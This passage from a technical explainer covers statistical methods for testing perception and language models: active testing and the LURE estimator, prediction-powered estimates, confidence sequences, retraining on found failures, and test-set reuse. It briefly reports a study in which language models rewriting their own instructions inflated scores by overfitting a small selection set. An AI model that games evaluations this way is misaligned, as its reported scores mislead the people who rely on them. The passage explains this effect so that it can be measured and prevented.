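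This result is not a hard test of the sampler, because the crash rate is high enough to estimate by direct simulation. At one crash every 332 miles, about 33,000 simulated miles would yield about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take 33 million miles, so a good sampler would save far more simulation.

The estimate also excludes perception errors, because Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all vehicles. The braking study includes random detector errors, but the car ahead always behaves the same way. A tester could vary both the traffic and the detections, but this would add more factors to each run's weight and make the estimate harder to keep stable.

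## Correcting the bias of adaptively chosen test images: active testing

The braking study could calculate importance weights because its loop drew every run from a known distribution. *Active testing* uses the same idea to choose images from a fixed, unlabelled collection, called a *pool*. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for cases where labels are expensive, for instance because an expert has to inspect every image. The method uses earlier results to choose which image to label next, then removes the resulting bias with a weighted average.

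A renderer automatically supplies the correct label for each image, but someone has to check what the images from an editor like SeFaR's or a generator like HyNeA's show. A tester who has 10,000 such images and time to check only 500 needs a way to choose those 500.

### The loop and its estimate

The system under test first gives its answer for every image in the pool. The loop then repeats these steps:

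1. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts how wrong the system's answer is likely to be on each unlabelled image.
2. The loop turns these predictions into selection probabilities and uses them to draw one image at random.
3. A person labels the image, and the loop records the system's *loss*, a number for how wrong its answer was. In a pass/fail test, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.
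4. If the tester wishes, the surrogate is retrained with the new label.

After M labels from a pool of N images, the estimated average loss is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where L_m is the loss on the m-th image, q_m is the probability with which the loop chose that image in that draw, and u_m is the probability the image would have had if every remaining image were equally likely. This is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, developed.

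Before draw m, N − m + 1 images remain, so u_m is 1/(N − m + 1). If the loop chose uniformly among them, q_m would equal u_m, the bracket would be zero and the weight would be 1. A chosen image gets a weight below 1 if q_m is greater than u_m, and above 1 if q_m is smaller. The correction shrinks as the labelled share of the pool grows. Once every image has a label, all weights are 1 and the estimate is exact.

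### Four scenes and two tests

Suppose a pool has four scenes, A to D, and the system fails only on A, so the true failure rate is 0.25. The tester can run only two tests. The loop predicts that a failure on A is likely, so it draws A first with probability 0.7 and, if the first draw is another scene, draws A second with probability 0.8.

The other three scenes have a loss of zero, so only A's weight matters. If A comes first, the weight is

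$$v_1 = 1 + \left(\frac{1/4}{0.7} - 1\right)\frac{4-2}{4-1} = 0.571$$

and if A comes second, it is

$$v_2 = 1 + \left(\frac{1/3}{0.8} - 1\right)\frac{4-2}{4-2} = 0.417$$

Dividing by the two tests gives the estimates:

| Outcome | Probability | Plain average | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.286 |
| A second | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.208 |
| A not tested | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
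| Expected value | | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The expected value of LURE is 0.7 × 0.286 + 0.24 × 0.208 = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The plain average is nearly twice the true rate because the loop tests A in 94% of runs.

The ordinary importance weights from the opening section would not work here. They would be 0.25 / 0.7 for a first draw and 0.25 / 0.8 for a second, and the expected estimate would be only 0.1625. The loop never tests the same scene twice, so after drawing A first, it has no failure left to find, and the second test pulls the average down. Farquhar and colleagues solve this by counting known losses at face value and weighting only the new one. After the second draw, this gives

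$$\frac{1}{4}\left(L_1 + \frac{L_2}{q_2}\right)$$

which is 0.25 if A came first. If A did not come first, it is 0.3125 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, which again averages 0.25. Every draw therefore supplies its own unbiased estimate, and LURE combines them, with more emphasis on the later ones.

LURE is also more precise than random selection in this example. Two scenes drawn at random include A half the time, so the estimate is either 0.5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.071 for LURE. LURE has this advantage only because the tester correctly suspected A.

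### Why the selection has to be random

The formula divides by q_m, so the tester has to know this probability, and every remaining image must have a positive probability of being chosen. If a deterministic rule ranks B and C as the most dangerous scenes and always tests those two, the estimate is 0 in every run, and no weighting can correct it. Farquhar and colleagues show that in general the estimate leaves out exactly the losses of the images that the loop could never choose.

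LURE therefore can't correct the results of HyNeA or the genetic searches, for the same reason importance weights can't. Recording the scenes afterwards doesn't help, because the probabilities have to be set before each draw.

A tester can still use a deterministic ranking as a guide. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning its scores into probabilities, or following the ranking most of the time and choosing at random the rest of the time. Kossen and colleagues give every image at least about a fifth of the probability it would have under random selection, which keeps the weights from growing much beyond 5.

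### Which image to choose

If the loop could draw images in proportion to their true losses, a single label would be enough to find the pool's exact average loss. For example, four images with losses of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 have an average loss of 0.25. The loop draws the first with probability 0.6, and with M = 1 its weight is 1 / (4 × 0.6), so the estimate is 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25. The second gives 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25, and the third gives the same. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this result holds for any pool with non-negative losses.

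Nobody knows the losses before labelling, so Kossen and colleagues use the expected loss instead:

$$q(i) \propto \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x_i)\, L(f(x_i), y)$$

Here f(x_i) is the system's answer on image i, and π(y | x_i) is the surrogate's probability for label y. If the system reports no pedestrian and the surrogate's probability of a pedestrian is 0.3, the expected loss in a pass/fail test is 0.3. An image with an expected loss of 0.02 would be one fifteenth as likely to be chosen.

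The surrogate's predictions must be able to differ from those of the tested system. A copy of the tested network would assign high confidence to the same wrong answers, so the loop would rarely choose those images, which matter most. Kossen and colleagues recommend a different type of model or an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the variance of the estimate depends on the squared loss. When the loss is uncertain, the loop should therefore draw images in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss rather than the expected loss. In a pass/fail test, that means the square root of the failure probability.

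This difference can cancel the whole benefit of adaptive selection. In the opening section's example, the pedestrian detector fails on 10% of rainy-night scenes and 0.1% of daytime scenes. Selecting scenes in proportion to these rates would put 84% of the tests on rainy nights. With 10,000 tests from a very large pool, the standard error would be 0.077 percentage points, exactly the same as with random selection. The square-root rule would put 34% of the tests on rainy nights and reduce the standard error to 0.045 percentage points. Setting a minimum selection probability also helps, because it mixes some random selection into proportional selection, and any such mix is more precise than either method alone.

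### Results on image classifiers

Kossen and colleagues' largest experiments tested networks trained on 50,000 or more images each from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They used an ensemble as the surrogate and repeated the test on 1,000 random pools of 1,000 test images each. To match the precision of random selection, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

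In a harder experiment, the tested networks were trained on only 250 images. On Fashion-MNIST, choosing test images by the tested network's own uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing them at random. The best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler model that took little compute to train and differed at most slightly in accuracy. It probably did best because it made different mistakes.

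The experiments also confirmed that the weights are necessary. Without them, the estimates clearly overstated the networks' error, as the plain average did for the four scenes.

With a poor surrogate, LURE's estimates are still correct on average over many runs, but a tester normally has only one run, and most individual runs can be misleading. Suppose a pool of 1,000 images contains 20 failures that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe, and each has only a fifth of the usual selection probability. With 100 labels, about 67% of runs miss all 20 and underestimate the failure rate. Finding one adds nearly 5 percentage points to the estimate, although all 20 make up only 2% of the pool.

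### Large language models

When the surrogate is a large language model, retraining it after every label would take too much computation. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples into the surrogate's prompt and then left it unchanged. The surrogate could also be much smaller than the tested model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worked well as a surrogate for testing the 70-billion-parameter version.

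On four text-classification tasks, the method reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random selection, and typically by 25% to 50%. If these figures are for squared error, the paper's usual measure, random selection would need about one and a half times as many labels to match the median result. The method therefore saves a useful number of labels, but far fewer than on the easier image datasets, where the factor was four.

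The method did badly when the 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the test of a model of the same size on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 sentences on which the tested model had the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabeled. Removing high-loss sentences from the pool solved the problem. A likely explanation is that a good surrogate predicts that the tested model will be right on these sentences, so the loop rarely draws them, and when it does draw one, its large loss is multiplied by a large weight. Oddly, the weaker surrogate did not have this problem.

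Wrong labels would be a problem even with a perfect selection rule, because LURE estimates the average loss according to the labels it receives.

Berrada and colleagues also tried the reverse situation, in which the labels are known but running the tested model takes a lot of compute. This is closer to testing with a renderer. They used the surrogate's loss on the known labels to guide the selection. The method was more precise than random selection on three of the four datasets and about equally precise on the fourth.

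### Adding a cheap second opinion

Berrada and colleagues used the surrogate only to choose what to label. Prediction-Powered Active Testing, published in July 2026, also uses another model's predictions in the estimate itself. This model, the *proxy*, labels the whole pool cheaply. The method then calculates the tested system's loss on every image as if the proxy's labels were correct. If L_i is the true loss on image i, P_i the loss according to the proxy and P̄ the average of P_i over the pool, it replaces L_i with

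$$L_i - \lambda\,(P_i - \bar{P})$$

and applies the LURE weights to the result. The term in brackets averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ the estimate stays unbiased, however bad the proxy is. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary LURE.

In the four-scene example, a perfect proxy would find a failure only on A, so P̄ is 0.25. With λ = 1, the adjusted loss is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for A and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for each of the others, so a single random draw gives the right answer. If the proxy wrongly finds a failure on B too, the adjusted losses are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. They still average 0.25, but they vary more.

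A proxy that shares the tested system's blind spots therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. This is a milder problem than for the image filters in the HyNeA section, where a shared blind spot could remove real failures from the results.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels per run and 1,000 runs. The tested system was a simple classifier, and the proxy was CLIP with no training on the task. The coverage column gives the share of runs in which a 90% confidence interval contained the pool's true average loss.

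| Method | Median squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.0013 | 83% |
| LURE | 0.0025 | 68% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.5 | 0.00010 | 90% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.00017 | 90% |

With λ = 0.5, the new method's squared error was about a thirteenth of random selection's. LURE did worse than random selection on the same dataset where Kossen and colleagues had needed only a quarter of the labels. The two studies tested different systems and used different surrogates, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suspect that their surrogate predicted the losses poorly. They also used the expected loss to choose images for the LURE baseline but the square-root rule for their own method, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the new method's advantage.

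Much of the gain didn't require adaptive selection. On the datasets where Ashouritaklimi and colleagues compared the parts of their method, random selection combined with the proxy beat both random selection alone and LURE, though the full method was more precise. On CIFAR-10, active statistical inference, an earlier method that also combines predictions with selective labelling, had a squared error of 0.000098, about the same as the best version of their method. A tester with a good proxy but no reliable surrogate could reasonably start with random selection combined with the proxy.

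### An unbiased answer about the wrong scenes

All of these estimates are for the pool, so they hold for ordinary use only if the pool is representative of it. Suppose a tester generates a pool for the pedestrian detector in which half the scenes are rainy nights. Active testing would estimate a failure probability of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05% on average. This is correct for the pool, but the detector's failure probability in use is 0.595%.

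A tester who knows how common each condition is can correct this with importance weights, multiplying rainy-night losses by 0.1 and daytime losses by 1.9 before applying LURE. The expected result is then 0.595%. The loop should also use these weighted losses when it chooses images, or it will label too many rainy-night images.

This correction fails if the pool lacks a condition, or if the scenes within a condition are unusual. A pool made from a genetic search's archive is likely to have both problems.

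Even a representative pool is only a sample. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for testing language models with few labels, treats this as a separate source of error. For a pass/fail test on N scenes drawn independently from ordinary use, the pool's failure rate lies, with 95% confidence, within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2N}}$$

of the true failure probability. For 1,000 scenes, this is 4.3 percentage points. The bound is cautious when failures are rare, but more labels from the same pool can't reduce it. The tester needs more scenes.

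### What stopping early does

It is tempting to check the result after every label and stop once it looks clear enough. LURE is unbiased only if the number of labels doesn't depend on the results. In the four-scene example, suppose the tester stops as soon as a test fails. If A comes first, M is 1 and the estimate is 1 / (4 × 0.7) = 0.357. The other outcomes don't change, so the expected estimate is

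$$0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.24 \times 0.208 = 0.30$$

instead of 0.25.

Confidence intervals have the same weakness. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value in 5% of runs if the tester calculates it once, after a number of tests fixed in advance. If the tester calculates it five times, at equally spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14%. Stopping when an interval looks convincing can make the real error rate much higher than 5%. The intervals for Prediction-Powered Active Testing also assume a fixed budget, and even then they are only approximately valid.

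*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) instead uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one computed after each label, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value. The tester can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. *RiLACS* (2021) applies the idea to election audits, where officials examine randomly drawn ballots until the interval confirms the reported result.

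One way to build such a sequence resembles a series of bets. For every candidate failure rate r, the method keeps a running product that starts at 1. After each draw, it multiplies the product by

$$1 + b\,(S - r)$$

where S is an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate from that draw. The method sets the bet b before the draw and keeps it small enough that the product can't become negative. If r is the true rate, S − r averages zero, so the product has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method discards every candidate whose product reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

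*CELEUS* combines this approach with a surrogate. On three text datasets, it needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard confidence sequence with random selection to narrow its interval to a width of 0.05. On AG News, a collection of news articles, it needed 5,840 labels instead of 15,336. But a version with random selection and no surrogate needed only 8,298, because its calculation accounted for the fixed pool. On all three datasets, this better calculation produced more than half of the reduction, and the surrogate and adaptive selection produced the rest.

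Hsu and Shekhar likewise found that random selection sometimes narrowed the interval faster than adaptive selection. If some images have a very small selection probability, a single draw can produce an extreme value of S, so the bets must stay small and the method takes longer to rule out wrong failure rates. Errors in the surrogate's predictions slow it down further. A tester who wants to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient can therefore finish sooner by spreading labels across the pool than by concentrating them on a few suspicious scenes.

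## Retraining on the failures found, and comparing systems afterwards

The loops described so far tested a system that never changed. But engineers look for failures to fix them, which for a neural network usually means retraining it on the scenes it got wrong. The retrained system will nearly always do better on those scenes, but this doesn't show that it fails less often in use. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, carried out this cycle of testing and retraining with V2XGen, a tool for testing cars that share their lidar data.

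### Scenes seen from several cars

In *cooperative perception*, cars exchange sensor data so that one can detect objects in another's view. If a truck hides a pedestrian from the test car, an oncoming car may have a clear view. Guo and colleagues tested six such systems. One combines raw lidar points, one combines finished detections, and four combine the networks' internal features.

V2XGen starts from recorded scenes in V2V4Real, a public collection of drives with cooperating cars, and makes up to three changes to each scene. It has five operations:

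- Insertion adds a car from a library of 3,483 models. V2XGen looks for a free spot on the road where at least one cooperating car can see more than 10% of the new object.
- Deletion removes an object and fills in the ground and any objects behind it.
- Scaling changes an object's length, width and height by up to 10% each.
- Rotation turns an object by 5 to 30 degrees.
- Translation moves an object to another place on the road.

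After each change, V2XGen simulates the lidar points each car would receive from its position and updates the labels. The perception system misses an object if none of its boxes overlaps the true box by more than half (the shared area divided by the combined area).

The score has one part for hidden objects and one for distant objects:

$$F = 0.5\sum_{\text{missed}} h_0 \prod_{i}(1-h_i) \; + \; 0.5\sum_{\text{missed}} r_0 \prod_{i}(1-r_i)$$

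Here h is the share of the object that is hidden, and r is its distance as a share of the lidar's maximum range. The index 0 stands for the test car and i for each cooperating car. Suppose the system misses a car that is 80% hidden from the test car and 10% hidden from its only partner. The missed car is at 60% of the test car's lidar range and 20% of the partner's. The first product is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so this miss adds 0.60 to the score. A miss adds the most when the partner had a good view and should have helped.

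V2XGen picks its operations at random, although Guo and colleagues call the method fitness-guided. It uses the fitness score only to decide which finished scenes to keep, for instance the top 15%. Unlike a genetic search, it doesn't go on to modify the best scenes.

### More errors, partly from fuller scenes

Guo and colleagues compared V2XGen with CooTest, an earlier tool that simulates bad weather and communication faults, and with a version of V2XGen that keeps scenes at random. These are the results for the six systems together. *Average precision* is a score out of 100 that penalises missed objects and false detections.

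| Method | Hidden objects missed | Distant objects missed | Share of hidden objects missed (mean) | Average precision (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2XGen | 11,271 | 5,381 | 37% | 50.9 |
| CooTest | 9,566 | 2,368 | 28% | 55.6 |
| V2XGen, random selection | 3,304 | 2,282 | 23% | 60.6 |

The paper's main result is an average improvement of 8.4% over the best baseline, which matches the relative drop in average precision compared with CooTest. The number of errors rose more, by 18% for hidden objects and 127% for distant ones.

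Selecting scenes by score more than tripled the number of hidden objects missed, but the share missed rose only from 23% to 37%. The selected scenes must therefore have contained about twice as many hidden objects. The score adds up all the misses in a scene, so crowded scenes tend to score higher even if the system is no worse at detecting each object.

### Was the retest independent?

Guo and colleagues randomly divided the V2V4Real test set into two halves. They generated scenes from the first half, retrained each system on them for ten epochs (passes through the training data), and tested it on scenes generated from the second half. On average, the retrained systems missed 54.9% fewer hidden objects and 30.2% fewer distant objects. Average precision rose by between 3.3% and 15.5%, depending on the system. On the unaltered test scenes, it rose by 6.4% on average, and the system that combines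 finished detections gained the most, at 16%.

The much smaller gain in average precision may mean that the retrained systems also produce more false detections. A system that reports more boxes will miss fewer objects, and the error counts don't include boxes with no object in them.

The retest used different scenes from the retraining, which is much better than replaying the old failures, but both halves come from the same nine drives. Since nine drives don't divide evenly, the split was probably by individual scenes, in which case near-identical moments from one drive could be in both halves. The halves also share the library of cars and the simulated lidar. A system could therefore improve by learning the streets on these drives or the look of the simulated cars. Learning the look of the simulated cars can't explain the gain on unaltered scenes, but Guo and colleagues don't say whether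 those scenes excluded the half used for retraining.

The experiment also has no control for the extra data. The original training didn't include these drives, so ten epochs on unaltered scenes from the first half might have helped too. Retraining one copy of each system on those scenes, and another on randomly selected V2XGen scenes, would show how much the search for failures contributed. A stricter retest would use drives not used in the retraining.

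### What repair does to the evidence

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies a model from software testing to this problem. In this model, a *failure region* is a set of scenes that all fail because of the same fault. If a test hits a region, engineers repair the fault, which removes the whole region and creates no new ones.

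Suppose two pedestrian detectors each fail on 1% of scenes in use. All of the first detector's failures belong to one region. The second detector has 1,000 separate regions, each making up 0.001% of use. Engineers run 1,000 random tests on each detector and repair every fault they find:

| | One large region | 1,000 small regions |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability before repair | 1% | 1% |
| Failures in 1,000 random tests | About 10 | About 10 |
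| Failures on the same tests after repair | 0 | 0 |
| Failure probability after repair | 0% | 0.99% |
| Failures in 1,000 new random tests | 0 | About 10 |

The old tests give the same result for both detectors, although one is now perfect and the other has hardly improved. An engineer who treated the replayed tests as 1,000 new ones without a failure would put the failure probability below 0.3%. The second detector's true failure probability is more than three times this limit. The calculation doesn't apply because the engineers repaired the detector until it passed these particular tests. New random tests would distinguish the two detectors.

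The size of the failure regions also affects which tests lead to the best repairs. Suppose a detector fails in low sun, which makes up 0.5% of its use, and on black coats on rainy nights, which make up 0.01%. A search runs 1,000 tests and finds 400 failures, all with black coats. Repairing that fault lowers the failure rate in the search from 40% to zero, but lowers the probability of failure in use only from 0.51% to 0.50%. A thousand tests drawn at random from normal use would find about five failures, but would almost certainly expose the low-sun fault. After repairing the faults they found, the expected probability of failure in use would be about 0.012%, roughly a fortieth of what it was after the search and repair.

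If black coats were the only problem, the search would be the better choice, because 1,000 random tests would miss it about nine times in ten. For a single region that makes up a share q of use, the expected failure probability after t independent tests and any repair is

$$q(1-q)^t \;\text{ for random tests} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(1-d)^t \;\text{ for directed tests}$$

where d is the chance that a directed test hits the region. Directed testing is better only if d is greater than q. Zhao and colleagues point to a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding many faults of this kind would barely improve reliability.

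Retraining has less predictable effects than the repairs in this model. It changes weights throughout the network, so it may remove several failure regions at once, shrink one without removing it, or create new ones. Because new regions may appear, even tests that the old system passed are not reliable evidence about the new one.

### Tests that flatter the other system

After retraining, engineers usually want to know whether the new system is better than the old one or a competitor's. Failures found by searching one system are a poor basis for this comparison, because the search targets that system's weaknesses.

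Phang and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 with 18 language models. They used each model in turn as a filter, removing the test questions that simple classifiers could answer from the model's internal features. No model rose in the ranking when it served as the filter, and all but the weakest, which were already at the bottom, dropped several places.

Some of the instability in the rankings was noise. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but after filtering with the strongest model they all scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change the models' order. Filtering with stronger models also kept more questions on which human annotators disagreed, which makes rankings depend heavily on questions whose official answer may be wrong. Invalid images can similarly dominate the failures from an image generator.

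More recent evidence comes from robots that take apart old laptops. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, tested three screw detectors. The Original detector learned from images of black screws, No-screw also saw objects that aren't screws, and Fixture also saw screw fixtures. A genetic search added a small, soft-edged patch of colour to each image and looked for faint patches that made the detector fail. Isaku and colleagues then ran each detector on the patches found for the others:

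| Detector | Failures on tests for Original | Failures on tests for No-screw | Failures on tests for Fixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 29.8% | 18.4% |
| No-screw | 16.6% | 37.3% | 8.3% |
| Fixture | 0.8% | 2.4% | 15.2% |

Every detector did worst on its own tests, and each set of tests produced a different ranking. No-screw came last on its own tests but first on Fixture's. Patches from random search gave the same ranking whichever detector they came from, with Fixture best, then No-screw, then Original. All these tests used only 25 underlying images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is as expected.

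A hard test can still compare systems fairly. *MMGist* (2026) cut a collection of 23,250 questions about images and other media to 7,262, mainly by removing questions that were too easy or that models could answer with little use of the image. Average scores fell by 20.3 points, but the ranking of 27 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses language models to write security tests for code, found a correlation above 0.9 between rankings from tests written by two separate groups of models. It also found no systematic advantage or disadvantage for the models that wrote the tests. Neither project selected its tests from the failures of a single model, which is probably why the rankings were consistent.

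### Fairer comparisons

One remedy is to search each system separately with the same budget. Isaku and colleagues did this with 20,000 evaluations per run, and ranking the detectors by failure rate on their own tests gave the same order as random search. The budgets must be equal because a longer search usually finds more failures. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows that extra attempts can also make a system look better. In its simulated chatbot ranking, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one when its developer tests several variants privately and publishes only the best. Even with equal budgets, the ranking can differ from that in random tests, as it did for two systems in the car-interior study.

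Pooling the tests from all the searches reduces the bias against any one system. When the three sets of screw tests are weighted equally, the failure rates are 30.4% for Original, 20.7% for No-screw and 6.1% for Fixture, the same order as with random search. But if a fourth detector is added later, the pool will contain no tests aimed at it, so it will probably look too good. The engineers would have to search for its failures too and rebuild the pool. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several models in a similar way, but they warn that this takes more resources and still selects too many questions with disputed answers. A pool of old failures is most useful for checking that a new version hasn't brought back a known fault.

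Only a separate random sample from the operating distribution compares failure probabilities. It needs many scenes when failures are rare, but running both systems on the same scenes reduces the number. Suppose system A fails on 60 of 10,000 scenes and system B on 40, with 30 failures in common. The scenes on which both fail or both pass don't affect the difference. Only 30 + 10 = 40 scenes do, so the standard error of the difference is about

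$$\frac{\sqrt{30+10}}{10{,}000} = 0.063 \text{ percentage points}$$

The measured difference is 0.2 points, more than three times the standard error. With a separate sample for each system, the standard error would be 0.1 points, and reaching the same precision would take about two and a half times as many scenes per system. A shared sample is the best of the three options for deciding which system to use.

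### How a reused test set leaks

A random sample also becomes a biased test if engineers keep using it to decide which version to keep. Suppose they retrain a detector ten times, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. On 1,000 scenes, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the lowest of the ten measured rates would be about 3.9%, although that version is no better than the others.

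The effect is smaller when versions tend to fail on the same scenes. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model selection, found that choosing models on the test set inflated accuracy, and that the inflation grew with the search budget. At the largest budget it was 0.27 points, about a fifth of a standard upper bound of 1.30 points.

Small test sets inflate scores much more when they are reused to choose between versions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposed changes were real improvements, so the loop had many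 chances to accept a change that scored better by luck.

Hiding the exact scores doesn't prevent the leak. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) calculates that for a small test set, six results that reveal only "better" or "worse" can be enough to inflate a score by at least 3 points out of 100 on average. In its simulation, the inflation reached 14 points.

Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring both the first and the current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so 64 questions are too few to confirm a small improvement.

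### What a reusable holdout guarantees

A *holdout* is a set of data reserved for checking a model after training. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how quickly reuse can make it unreliable. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no model can predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They then picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout, because the attributes had been chosen partly for their chance correlations with the holdout labels.

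Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, puts a program between the engineers and the holdout. Applied to a perception system, it would work with two random samples, an open one that engineers can study freely and a locked one that only the program can read:

1. The engineers submit a new version, and the program calculates its failure rate on both samples.
2. If the rates differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the program returns the rate from the open sample. The engineers learn only that the two roughly agree.
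3. If they differ by more, the program returns the rate from the locked sample with a little noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues prove that with a chosen probability, all answers given within the budget are close to the true rates, even if engineers design each version in response to earlier answers. The locked examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. For m versions, a budget of B, a tolerance of τ and a probability of error of β, the required number is of the order of

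$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

The number of versions appears only inside logarithms, so the locked sample can be used to answer a huge number of questions as long as few of them count against the budget.

The constants this expression leaves out are very large. For 100 versions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million locked scenes. A new random sample of about 1,660 scenes for each version would give the same guarantee with 166,000 scenes in total. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. In their experiment, a threshold of 4 percentage points and 10,000 holdout examples were enough to prevent the false 63%.

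A threshold of 4 points is far too coarse for rare failures. If the pedestrian detector failed on 0.6% of the open sample and 4% of the locked one, the program would usually treat the two rates as agreeing and return 0.6%. The open sample also can't be an archive of failures from a search. If the detector failed on 8% of that archive and 0.6% of the locked sample, nearly every question would use up some of the budget.

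Rendered scenes come with labels, so it is simpler to draw a new random sample of them after each retraining. A reusable holdout makes more sense for recorded images that people have to label by hand, provided engineers only need to detect large differences. In either case, a scene that has been added to the training data can no longer be used for testing.
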